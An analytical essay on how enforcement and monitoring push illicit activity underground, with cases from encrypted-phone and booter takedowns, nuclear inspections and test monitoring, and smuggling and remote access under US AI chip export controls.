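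One of the available providers was ANOM, which the FBI had been secretly running with help from an informant who had previously sold such phones. Every message sent on an ANOM phone also reached the police. According to the FBI, the service had about 3,000 active users before Sky ECC closed and about 9,000 when the operation ended in June 2021. Police forces around the world then announced more than 800 arrests.

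Displacement helped the police in this case. They knew that closing one network would send its customers looking for another, and they controlled one that those customers might choose. The police must have detected a far higher share of the people who moved to ANOM than they would have on a network unknown to them. Hansa had worked the same way, but ANOM lasted much longer and attracted users who had far more to lose.

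The police had to give up this advantage to use it fully, because making mass arrests and bringing the messages to court showed every remaining customer that a phone company could belong to the FBI. Traffickers may respond by switching from specialist phones to an ordinary messaging app, where they are hidden among millions of lawful users. They may also use phones less and meet people in person, which is slower and limits how many partners they can deal with. In either case, the police could no longer reach many traffickers by breaking into one network. It is hard to establish how many traffickers made these changes, because the police lost sight of those who did.

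### What dispersal costs the people who disperse

Cryptomarket customers send money to sellers they can't identify and have little protection if the drugs never arrive, so a long record of good reviews is valuable. A vendor who starts again under a new name loses that record, which probably explains why two-thirds of the vendors whom van Wegberg and Verburgh traced kept their old names and keys, even though this made them easier to follow. The revived booters also kept the same or similar names, but still lost most of their visitors.

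Small services can also be less reliable. Collier and colleagues observed that after a takedown, new customers could overwhelm a small booter until it stopped working properly. Customers who scatter also have more trouble telling a reliable seller from a fraud, and police can deliberately make this harder. Around the December 2022 seizures, Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered that such attacks are illegal. They received only about 7,000 visits in two months. Light Blue Touchpaper argues that their larger purpose was to make users wonder whether the next booter also belonged to the police. HackForums users did express more fear of arrest than five years earlier, though several other police campaigns could have caused this.

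A market's operators can also create distrust. In 2015, the operators of Evolution closed the site and disappeared with their customers' money. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, a study of 39 cryptomarkets, estimates that the number of active vendor names fell by 910 after Evolution closed, compared with 627 after Operation Onymous, a police operation across 17 countries. Evolution was the largest market at the time, so its closure would have been disruptive whatever the cause. But the comparison suggests that theft by a market's operators can do at least as much damage as a large police operation.

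Some people decide the trade is no longer worth it. After the first wave of booter seizures, one operator wrote that his illegal income was risky and unsustainable, and others offered their software for sale or looked for ordinary programming work. But new booters replaced them within weeks, because customers still wanted attacks and setting up a service took little skill or money.

Britain had more success when it tried to reduce demand. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people in the UK who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while the number on American targets continued to rise. Like the consumer campaign against hake in Chile, the advertisements gave nobody a reason to look for a more private seller. They seem to have worked mainly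 on people who hadn't yet bought an attack, and growth resumed a few months after the campaign ended.

Dispersal most disrupts activities that need a steady supply of strangers. A booter gets no customers if nobody can find it, and a drug vendor without reviews has to persuade people to take a chance on him. A small group whose members already know and trust each other doesn't need a public website or a reputation among strangers. It could move to a private channel much more easily, and the police would have no large market to seize.

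## Disclosure and concealment in arms control

The FBI had to reveal that it ran ANOM before it could make full use of the messages it had collected. Governments face a similar choice when they discover another state's hidden weapons programme. Publishing a satellite photograph may win support for sanctions, but it shows the accused state what the satellite can see. The disclosure dilemma is this choice between using evidence of a violation and protecting the source or method that produced it.

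Monitors have less power in arms control than in policing. Inspectors can usually enter a country only if its government agrees, and that government may be the one evading inspection. Secret weapons programmes are also so rare that nobody can calculate a reliable detection rate. The evidence therefore comes mostly from individual cases, most of which have more than one plausible explanation.

### Why a government may keep a violation secret

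Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Secrets in Global Governance*, distinguish what a government gains by disclosing evidence of a violation from what it loses. The "incrimination benefit" is the gain from exposing the violation, for example when other countries agree to punish it. The "adaptation cost" is the harm done when others change their behaviour because of what they learn from the evidence. The government faces a dilemma only when both are substantial, because it stays silent if it has nothing to gain and publishes if it has nothing to lose.

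When a government publishes photographs of a concealed nuclear site, the accused state learns from them, and other states with secret programmes can also see them and move their own work out of sight. A government may therefore hold back strong evidence against a minor violator to keep watching a more dangerous one.

Carnegie and Carson give an example from the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Germany released drone photographs of mass graves. According to an account they quote, the release alerted Serbian leaders, who went back to the graves and scattered the evidence.

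Disclosure had a similar drawback in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which showed that Moscow had broken a promise and won support for making it withdraw them. In a draft chapter of the book, Carnegie and Carson quote a March 1963 CIA memo warning that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future." Another memo that month concluded that the disclosures had damaged American intelligence collection. These memos are weaker evidence than the Yugoslav case because they record what an intelligence agency expected its target to do, and such agencies have an interest in arguing for secrecy.

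Leaving out the sensitive details is rarely a good solution. Governments have reasons to lie about their rivals, so others may not believe an accusation without the evidence behind it.

Disclosure can also be harmless. A state may learn that a satellite is watching its nuclear site but lack the money to move the work underground. Or it may already know about the satellite and learn little from the disclosed photograph.

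Besides protecting its sources, a government may keep a violation secret to protect the rule itself. Carnegie and Carson (2018) argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that news of a violation can lead other states to conclude that violations are common and that breaking the rule would do little damage to their reputation. A neighbour may also feel threatened and start its own weapons programme. Publicity helps to organise pressure if the enforcing state can still make the violator stop, but otherwise it may only create more violators. American records show that officials hid other states' nuclear progress when they thought it was irreversible and likely to provoke others.

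When a state withholds evidence of another state's secret weapons programme, it can be hard to tell whether it wants to protect its sources or avoid alarming that state's neighbours. In 1978, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was lying about its secret nuclear weapons programme, but it did not publish them. It may have had either motive, or both.

Silence about a violation can also make it easier for the violator to stop. *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2021), which draws on interviews and archives from the IAEA and the American and apartheid South African governments, argues that a state is more likely to end a secret programme if it can deny that the programme ever existed. Such denials are possible because much nuclear technology has civilian uses. But inspectors who know little about a past programme will find it harder to check for a new one.

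### India's preparations in 1995 and 1998

The United States tried a compromise with India in 1995 by showing its evidence only to the Indian government. Burr (2013) describes this in an edited collection of declassified American records for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

Late that year, American satellites photographed activity at Pokhran, the desert site where India had tested a nuclear device in 1974. The pictures, which one analyst called "clear as mud," showed trucks, people and cables that might connect to a device in a test shaft. The cables seemed to change shape from one day to the next, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from another angle.

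By 10 December, American officials were worried enough to protest. The ambassador, Frank Wisner, met Prime Minister Narasimha Rao's principal secretary, showed him a satellite photograph of the site and warned that a test would backfire. President Clinton then telephoned Rao, who said India would act responsibly. The State Department wanted to avoid public statements, but the *New York Times* published the story on 15 December.

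India did not test, though the protest may not have been the reason. Rao had authorised the preparations, but according to Burr he was never going to order a test, partly because he was ambivalent about nuclear weapons. In January 1996, a State Department analyst wrote that it would be typical of Rao to let the scientists prepare for a test without authorising one. Rao also had to consider sanctions, so American pressure may have confirmed a decision he was already inclined to make.

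Atal Bihari Vajpayee, whose party favoured nuclear testing, became India's prime minister in 1998. India's tests on 11 and 13 May surprised American intelligence, and Pakistan followed with its own on 28 May. Burr writes that India had learned from 1995 and earlier episodes and hid the new preparations much better, as part of a wider deception campaign.

The photograph that the United States showed India probably helped India learn what to hide, because it revealed how much detail the satellites could capture and which part of the site they were watching. But India learned from the newspaper story that Washington had noticed the preparations, and would have learned this from the protest even without a photograph. With its own space programme, India would also have known roughly what satellites could do. These other sources complicate the common account of the episode as a simple lesson about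 disclosure.

The main rival explanation is that American intelligence had the evidence in 1998 but failed to use it. Burr says that satellite imagery could have given early warning but that nobody analysed it in time. If so, India's concealment was incomplete, and quicker analysis might have exposed it.

American analysts also had reasons not to expect a test. An influential group at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory doubted India's technical ability and thought Indian scientists knew their own weaknesses too well to want a test. In October 1996, American officials were reassured when a leading Indian nuclear scientist said that India's capability did not need testing. Yet Vajpayee had already asked Wisner in August what would happen if India started underground tests, and the embassy had concluded that he favoured testing.

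The two explanations can both be true. Concealment can work without removing every sign of an activity. It may be enough to make the signs look less urgent, so that a busy analyst looks at other pictures first. In 1995, analysts studied Pokhran closely for weeks and still could not agree on what they saw. In 1998, better concealment would have made the pictures harder to interpret, and the belief that India would not test gave analysts less reason to try.

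The records aren't enough to show how much each cause contributed. Those Burr published date from 1995 and 1996, and the State Department withheld more than 20 others in full. For India's concealment in 1998, Burr relies on a history of American nuclear intelligence by Jeffrey Richelson. The case is good evidence that India adapted after 1995, but weak evidence that one photograph caused the surprise of 1998.

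### Iraq and the limits of declared sites

Iraq hid its nuclear weapons work from inspectors who were already visiting its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft had bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha, in June 1981. Iraq later pursued a bomb mainly through enrichment, which increases the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Enrichment work is harder to spot and bomb than a large reactor because it can take place in buildings that look like ordinary factories or laboratories.

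Critics of the strike argue that it drove the Iraqi programme underground. The order of events is consistent with this, and a government that has just lost a visible reactor has an obvious reason to hide its replacement. But the order of events doesn't show what Iraq would have done if the reactor had survived. It might have tried to build a bomb anyway, and it would have had to hide at least part of that work because it had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbade it to acquire nuclear weapons. The strike could also have delayed Iraq by closing off one route to a bomb while making its leaders more determined to follow another.

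Osirak is in any case a poor test of surveillance, because Israel bombed the reactor instead of relying on inspections. A government that has been bombed learns to avoid being a target, whether or not its activity is prohibited, while a government under inspection learns mainly how to pass the next one.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks whether states use nuclear material for peaceful purposes, inspected Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear complex for years. Its inspectors mainly checked the material Iraq had declared, at the places where Iraq said it was. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors returned with much wider powers and discovered secret work they had missed. The Washington Institute quotes Dimitri Perricos, who led the IAEA team, as saying that before the war inspectors had seen only two reactors, a small storage facility and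 a small fabrication plant. Most of the secret development work had taken place in a part of the complex they had never visited.

Under the inspection rules, Iraq in effect knew which buildings inspectors would not visit. Inspectors could check the declared reactors perfectly and still have almost no chance of finding the undeclared work nearby. Visiting the same buildings more often would not have helped.

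Many governments had wanted the IAEA to work this way. According to the IAEA's bulletin (1997), some states opposed "fishing expeditions" for undeclared material. The agency's use of information from outside sources, especially other countries' satellites and intelligence services, was also politically sensitive.

The discoveries in Iraq changed this. In 1991 and 1992, the IAEA's director, Hans Blix, persuaded its governing board to confirm that the agency could demand special inspections beyond the usual ones, require states to provide the designs of new facilities early, and accept that the agency could use all available information, including intelligence from governments. The Acronym Institute, which followed disarmament negotiations, notes that the board also approved voluntary reporting of nuclear exports, since Iraq had bought much of its technology abroad.

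In North Korea, inspectors found another reason to look beyond declarations when traces they wiped from equipment did not match what the government had declared. A state can change its written records more easily than it can remove every particle from a laboratory, so sampling made a false declaration riskier.

In 1997, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. A state that accepts it must declare a much wider range of activities, including some research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can take environmental samples and visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice, which addresses the gap at Tuwaitha.

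The IAEA's Additional Protocol raises the risk of detection for hidden nuclear work as well as declared work, so it should make hiding less attractive. But it does not let inspectors search a whole country at will, and each state can decide whether to accept it. Its effect is also hard to measure. In the early 2000s, the IAEA had no system for assessing how well its stronger safeguards detected undeclared activity.

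### Sharing intelligence with the IAEA

Once the IAEA could use intelligence, governments could give the agency their evidence in confidence instead of publishing it or keeping it secret. Inspectors could then check the claim and announce their conclusion without revealing the source.

The benefit depends on how well the agency keeps secrets. Suppose publishing a photograph would bring a government benefits worth 50 but lose it intelligence worth 80, so it keeps the photograph to itself. Sharing the photograph with inspectors might bring a benefit of only 40, because fewer governments see the proof, but the government loses the 80 only if the secret leaks. If the chance of a leak is 10%, the expected loss is 8 and sharing is worthwhile. If the chance is above 50%, the government would again keep the photograph to itself.

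Inspections always carry some risk of exposing intelligence sources, even if nobody leaks anything. When inspectors ask to visit an unmarked building, the government that owns it knows that someone has told them about it. It may then look for an informer or examine what satellites could have seen.

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested whether better protection for secrets led to more disclosure and fewer violations. They assembled new data on when governments gave intelligence to the IAEA and analysed every case of nuclear proliferation they could identify. Their documents came from the IAEA, the CIA and several historical archives. They found that after the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, governments shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

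The rise in sharing fits their theory well, since governments that feared leaks should become more willing to share when the risk falls. A review of the book, *Briefly Noted* (2021), gives the practical example of US intelligence allowing the IAEA to insist on visiting additional sites in Iran.

The fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret because, like a fall in drug seizures, it could also mean that evaders had learned to hide better. The increase in shared intelligence makes this somewhat less likely, since more information should have led to more suspicions if secret activity had stayed the same. But a small number of states could still have hidden their activity very well.

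The IAEA adopted its reforms in the same period that the Cold War ended, South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, and Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear programmes to each other's inspectors. Any comparison of the years before and after the reforms has to separate the effect of confidentiality from the effects of these other changes. The finding is therefore good evidence that confidentiality encourages sharing, but more tentative evidence that it reduces proliferation.

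Governments that supply intelligence gain influence over where inspectors look. According to *Briefly Noted*, the United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country does, and this has led to closer scrutiny of states such as Iran than of American partners such as Pakistan. A confidential system makes this bias harder for outsiders to notice, because they can't see what information a government has held back.

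Inspectors also risk their credibility when they rely on secret intelligence from others. In 2003, the IAEA examined documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger and found that they were forgeries. If it had repeated the claim without checking, it would have helped spread a false accusation. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) concludes that sharing intelligence creates risks for both intelligence agencies and inspectorates, but that arms control agreements can't be verified effectively without it.

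### What inspectors can verify in Iran

Inspectors can use intelligence to decide where to look, but they still need permission to go there. Since June 2025, they have been unable to inspect most of Iran's nuclear programme.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations. That day, Iran also told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attack on 22 June.

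According to the IAEA's November 2026 report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published in Persian, the agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further attacks on nuclear sites.

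The table shows what the agency knew in November 2026.

| | What the IAEA knows | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Bushehr nuclear power plant | Inspectors visited in September 2026 | |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | Iran had about 440 kg before the June 2025 strikes | How much remains and where it is |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Iran declared it in June 2025 | Its exact location, its status and whether it holds nuclear material |
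| Facilities damaged in the attacks | No outward sign of repair or rebuilding | What is happening inside and what equipment survives |

The enriched uranium matters most. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026), a bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90%, so material at 60% is close to weapons grade. The whole stockpile weighs less than a small car. Before the strikes, inspectors could check it directly, but every month without access gives Iran more opportunities to move it.

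Satellites can only partly replace inspections. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that satellites have recorded vehicles near the Isfahan tunnels, where diplomats believe the new plant may be. A photograph can show that a lorry arrived, but not whether it carried uranium, tools or concrete. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). This is useful evidence about large construction work, but weak evidence about a small workshop or a hidden store.

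The IAEA says it can't conclude that Iran has kept its declared material in peaceful use. That doesn't mean Iran has diverted any of it. The agency has no way to check, so it would have to say the same if the uranium were still under the rubble. Iran has long denied seeking a nuclear bomb.

Iran is also not a clear example of surveillance driving an activity underground. Inspectors lost access because of the attacks and the political conflict that followed, not because Iran had learned to pass their inspections. With almost no inspection left, the detection rate must have fallen sharply, but nobody outside Iran can tell whether prohibited activity has increased.

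Pressure has not yet restored inspectors' access. The board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's other conditions were met.

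### How monitors caught up with nuclear testing

Nuclear test bans show that monitors can get better at detecting violations even when violators have a plausible way to hide them. In the late 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating an end to all nuclear tests. Both could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, because these release radioactive particles that winds carry across borders. Underground explosions were harder to detect because they produce seismic waves like those of an earthquake, and the instruments of the time often couldn't tell a small test from a natural tremor.

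American scientists then worked out that a tester could weaken the seismic waves from a nuclear explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. An American experiment in 1966 confirmed that this works, though less well than first calculated. Opponents of a complete ban argued that the Soviet Union could use the method to cheat. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviets saw inspections as a cover for spying. By early 1963, the Americans were asking for seven visits a year and the Soviets were offering three.

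In August 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union settled for a partial treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. They then carried out hundreds more tests underground. The treaty changed how they tested but led to little concealment, since the tests were legal and rivals could detect most of them. It also greatly reduced radioactive fallout, though the weapons programmes continued.

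Legal testing also helped the monitors. Each explosion gave seismologists a new recording, and some governments announced the time or place of their tests, so researchers could check their methods. They learned to distinguish explosions from earthquakes by comparing different kinds of seismic waves. A total ban in 1963 would have left them with far fewer examples to study.

Better seismic instruments can offset the muffling of an explosion. Seismic magnitude is logarithmic, so waves one-tenth as large register one unit lower. If muffling lowers an explosion from magnitude 4 to magnitude 3, a network that can detect only magnitude 4 and above will miss it until its instruments improve enough to detect magnitude 3. But earthquakes are roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so the monitor then has to rule out many more natural events.

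Monitors probably also mistook some permitted tests for violations. After a 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Seismologists later showed that waves travelled more efficiently through the rock beneath the main Soviet test site than through the rock in Nevada, so an explosion there produced a stronger signal than an American test of the same size.

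A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996. It has not entered into force because several countries whose approval it needs, including the United States and India, have not ratified it. But its monitoring network already operates, with about 300 stations, and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was very small.

India's 1998 tests show that detection still had limits. Burr notes that seismic instruments outside India did not register the two tests India said it carried out on 13 May. They may have been very small or produced less than India claimed. For the three tests two days earlier, India claimed a combined yield of slightly over 55 kilotons, while some Western scientists estimated 10 to 15. A network that reliably detects large tests may therefore still miss a small enough one.

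Monitors of nuclear tests have advantages that nuclear inspectors in Iran lack. An explosion sends a signal through the ground that instruments in other countries can record whether or not the testing government cooperates, while a store of uranium sends no comparable signal. A single mistake in muffling the explosion could also expose the test to the whole world.

### When monitoring reveals too much

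Seismic monitoring also has the advantage of revealing little else about a country's defences, while on-site inspectors may see much more. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring strong enough to verify an arms agreement may reveal too much about a state's defences for the state to accept it. On this view, some agreements fail even when both sides would prefer fewer weapons and neither intends to cheat.

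If two rivals agree to keep no more than ten missile launchers each, each side needs to know where the other's ten are and search the places where an eleventh could be hidden. But a side that knows the location of all ten could destroy them in a surprise attack. With less access, it couldn't be sure that its rival was respecting the limit.

Let *m* stand for the amount of monitoring. A rival needs at least some amount, *m*₁, to detect cheating in time to respond. The monitored state can accept at most another amount, *m*₂, before it becomes too vulnerable. An agreement is possible only if

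*m*₁ ≤ *m*₂

If verifying the limit on launchers requires a monitoring level of 6 and the state can safely accept only 4, negotiating over the number of inspections will not solve the problem. The two sides need a way to verify the limit with less exposure or to make exposure less dangerous.

By the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to let each other's inspectors into missile facilities that they had once treated as secret. Each also had nuclear-armed submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, so revealing the location of some land-based missiles did not leave it defenceless. Inspectors could count particular objects without learning how they worked. These agreements show that the conflict between transparency and security depends on the weapons and the inspection procedures, and that it can change over time.

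Another objection is that satellites already reveal much of what a state wants to protect. If a rival knows where a factory is, letting an inspector inside may add little military risk. This argument is stronger for large buildings than for mobile weapons, underground sites or the layout of a laboratory.

Arms agreements can also fail for simpler reasons. One side may expect to win an arms race, or its leaders may face opposition at home. A government that wants to cheat can use security as an excuse to refuse inspections. The Soviet Union really did worry about espionage in 1963, but the same objection would have protected any secret tests it wanted to conduct.

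Iran's position in 2026 has the same ambiguity. A government that expects more air strikes has good reason to conceal where its surviving uranium and equipment are, whether or not it is building a bomb. Confidential inspections could reduce the risk, but only if Iran trusted the IAEA not to share its findings with the governments that had bombed Iranian facilities, one of which is the agency's largest supplier of intelligence.

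## Smuggling and remote access under AI chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of its most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have responded by buying weaker chips that comply with the rules, renting computing power from data centres in other countries, and buying smuggled chips. Only the smuggling clearly depends on hiding from the American officials who track exported chips. Like nuclear inspectors, these officials can visit a building abroad only if the local government allows it.

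### What the controls restrict and how officials check

A company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, to export chips above certain performance limits to China. The limits mainly affect Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips. BIS says the aim is to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage.

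The controls still apply after the first sale, so a dealer in Malaysia who resells a restricted chip to China also needs a licence. They also cover the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), however, officials dispute whether the rules ever let these subsidiaries buy chips without a licence.

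BIS investigates violations, imposes fines and can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts what American technology others may sell it. The Justice Department brings criminal charges. BIS agents can also carry out an end-use check, a visit to see whether the chips are where the buyer said they would be and are being used for the stated purpose.

Such a visit shows only where the chips are on that day, and manufacturers' visits have the same limitation. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, quotes a press report about a broker whose $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. The study still counts the order among its smuggling cases. Comparing the chips on site with a company's import records is a stronger check because it can also reveal chips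 that the company never installed.

### From performance limits to rented computing

The 2022 rules included a limit on how fast chips could exchange data with each other. Nvidia soon began selling the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 chips that met the new limits. Nvidia could work out what to change by reading the rules, without learning anything from enforcement. It also had nothing to hide, since the new chips were legal and BIS could read their specifications.

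In October 2023, BIS replaced the limit on data exchange with one on performance density, which compares a chip's processing power with its size. This stopped sales of the A800 and H800. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, exporters also had to notify BIS before selling some chips just below the new limits. Nvidia responded in February 2024 with the H20, which Epoch AI describes as heavily downgraded. Each redesign kept sales going, but the tighter limits weakened the chips China could legally buy.

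Chinese buyers could also obtain restricted chips through companies in third countries, an old way around trade embargoes. People were using it for AI chips before BIS had done much to stop them. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early report by the policy institute IAPS, described possible smuggling routes and found smuggling already happening on a limited scale. The October 2023 rules extended licence requirements to 43 countries, partly because China was using other countries as transit points.

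Smuggling grew as the controls tightened. In April 2025, the United States began requiring licences for the H20, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between then and July. The restriction gave buyers a stronger reason to turn to smuggling, which they already knew how to use. Individual smugglers may also have learned from searches and arrests, but the restriction could explain the overall growth without that.

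Much of the trade is open once the chips reach China, where selling them isn't illegal. The smuggling is therefore underground mainly on the export side, where American law applies. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchase by universities and research institutions.

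Renting computing power requires even less concealment, because a company in Beijing can use chips in Malaysia over the internet without moving them. Enforcement did not create this method either, since cloud companies were renting out computing power long before the export controls, but the controls made it much more attractive. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers.

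Companies had good reason to think renting restricted chips was legal. The October 2023 rules barred exports of these chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but didn't expressly mention renting. The American law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that in May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trains AI models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited military use. The warning applied to some uses and did not ban renting in general.

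The move to foreign data centres therefore displaced the activity, with little sign that anyone was hiding it. An American official could in principle have asked the operators who their customers were.

### The main smuggling cases

The three best-known investigations are at very different legal stages.

| Case | Main claim | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | Hao Global, a Texas company, sent restricted chips to China | The company pleaded guilty |
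| Super Micro | People linked to the server maker diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company | Charges against three people, March 2026 |
| Megaspeed | A Singaporean cloud company may have diverted chips to China | Criminal investigation; no charges announced as of 17 November 2026 |

The Hao Global case has the firmest evidence but is small. According to Epoch, the plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100 chips reached China.

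The Super Micro case is much larger, but the charges were unproven when prosecutors announced them. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that a co-founder of the company is among the accused. According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and most of the servers the front company ordered went there.

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring systems picked up signs that the company might be diverting chips, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In May 2025, the department asked Nvidia for sales records. The next month, BIS agents and Singaporean police did an end-use check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took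 over the criminal investigation.

According to press reports quoted by Epoch, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 could be in China or somewhere the inventory didn't cover. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026).

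In their joint statement of 17 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments announced no charges against Megaspeed or its chief executive, but said that the authorities had charged 17 people in six other smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on the company despite repeated warnings.

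Long investigations also affect what evaders can learn and when. In the Super Micro case, BIS stopped shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public, so that company's managers would have known something was wrong. Other smugglers had less to learn from until prosecutors published their allegations.

Like arrest figures in the drug trade, these cases can't show whether smugglers have become better at hiding.

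### How many chips reached China

Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had moved chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch calculated this figure in two ways, because a smuggled chip must leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China.

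The first method starts with indictments and press reports about missing or diverted chips. The reported chips add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, including about 252,000 from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. Epoch reduces the total to account for false or exaggerated claims, and allows for the possibility that none of the missing Megaspeed chips went to China. It then increases the total to account for undetected smuggling.

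This last adjustment depends on an assumed detection rate, which Epoch puts at about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch's main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%. If 140,000 of the H100-equivalents in known cases reached China, the total would be 175,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 560,000 at 25% and 1.4 million at 10%.

The second method follows the earlier CNAS study and multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips, the total would be 120,000. Epoch also assumes that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass these sellers, which would raise the total to about 146,000.

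Through 2025, the first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000. This agreement is reassuring, but the methods aren't fully independent, because some cases appear in both and journalists supplied much of the evidence for each.

The estimate also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If a company stopped buying smuggled chips and rented chips in Malaysia instead, the estimate would fall even if the company's computing power stayed the same.

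Epoch's headline figure of 660,000 measures computing power over two years, while CNAS's estimate of about 140,000 counts individual chips in 2024 alone, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth in smuggling. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) also gives an extremely wide range, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. A third estimate, by the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure, so it isn't an independent check.

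Epoch's estimates for separate years are a better guide, since they use the same general method.

| Epoch's median estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 169,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 159,000 | 480,000 |

The number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds, while their computing power tripled because smugglers switched to newer models. This increase is uncertain because the ranges for the two years overlap, with the 2024 range extending up to 419,000 H100-equivalents and the 2025 range starting at 189,000.

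The figures also can't show whether smuggling has become harder to detect, because Epoch uses one range of detection rates for the whole period. That range is based on a guess about how much smuggling stays hidden.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026, the United States brought rented computing power explicitly under its export controls. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply restricted chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to some companies. The rule covers those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in any country under an American arms embargo, including China.

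The rule measures computing power in total processing performance, or TPP. For a single chip, this is

*TPP* = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the rule's threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100s. Epoch's figures imply that a newer B200 chip equals about 2.5 H100s, so about 300 B200s would reach the threshold.

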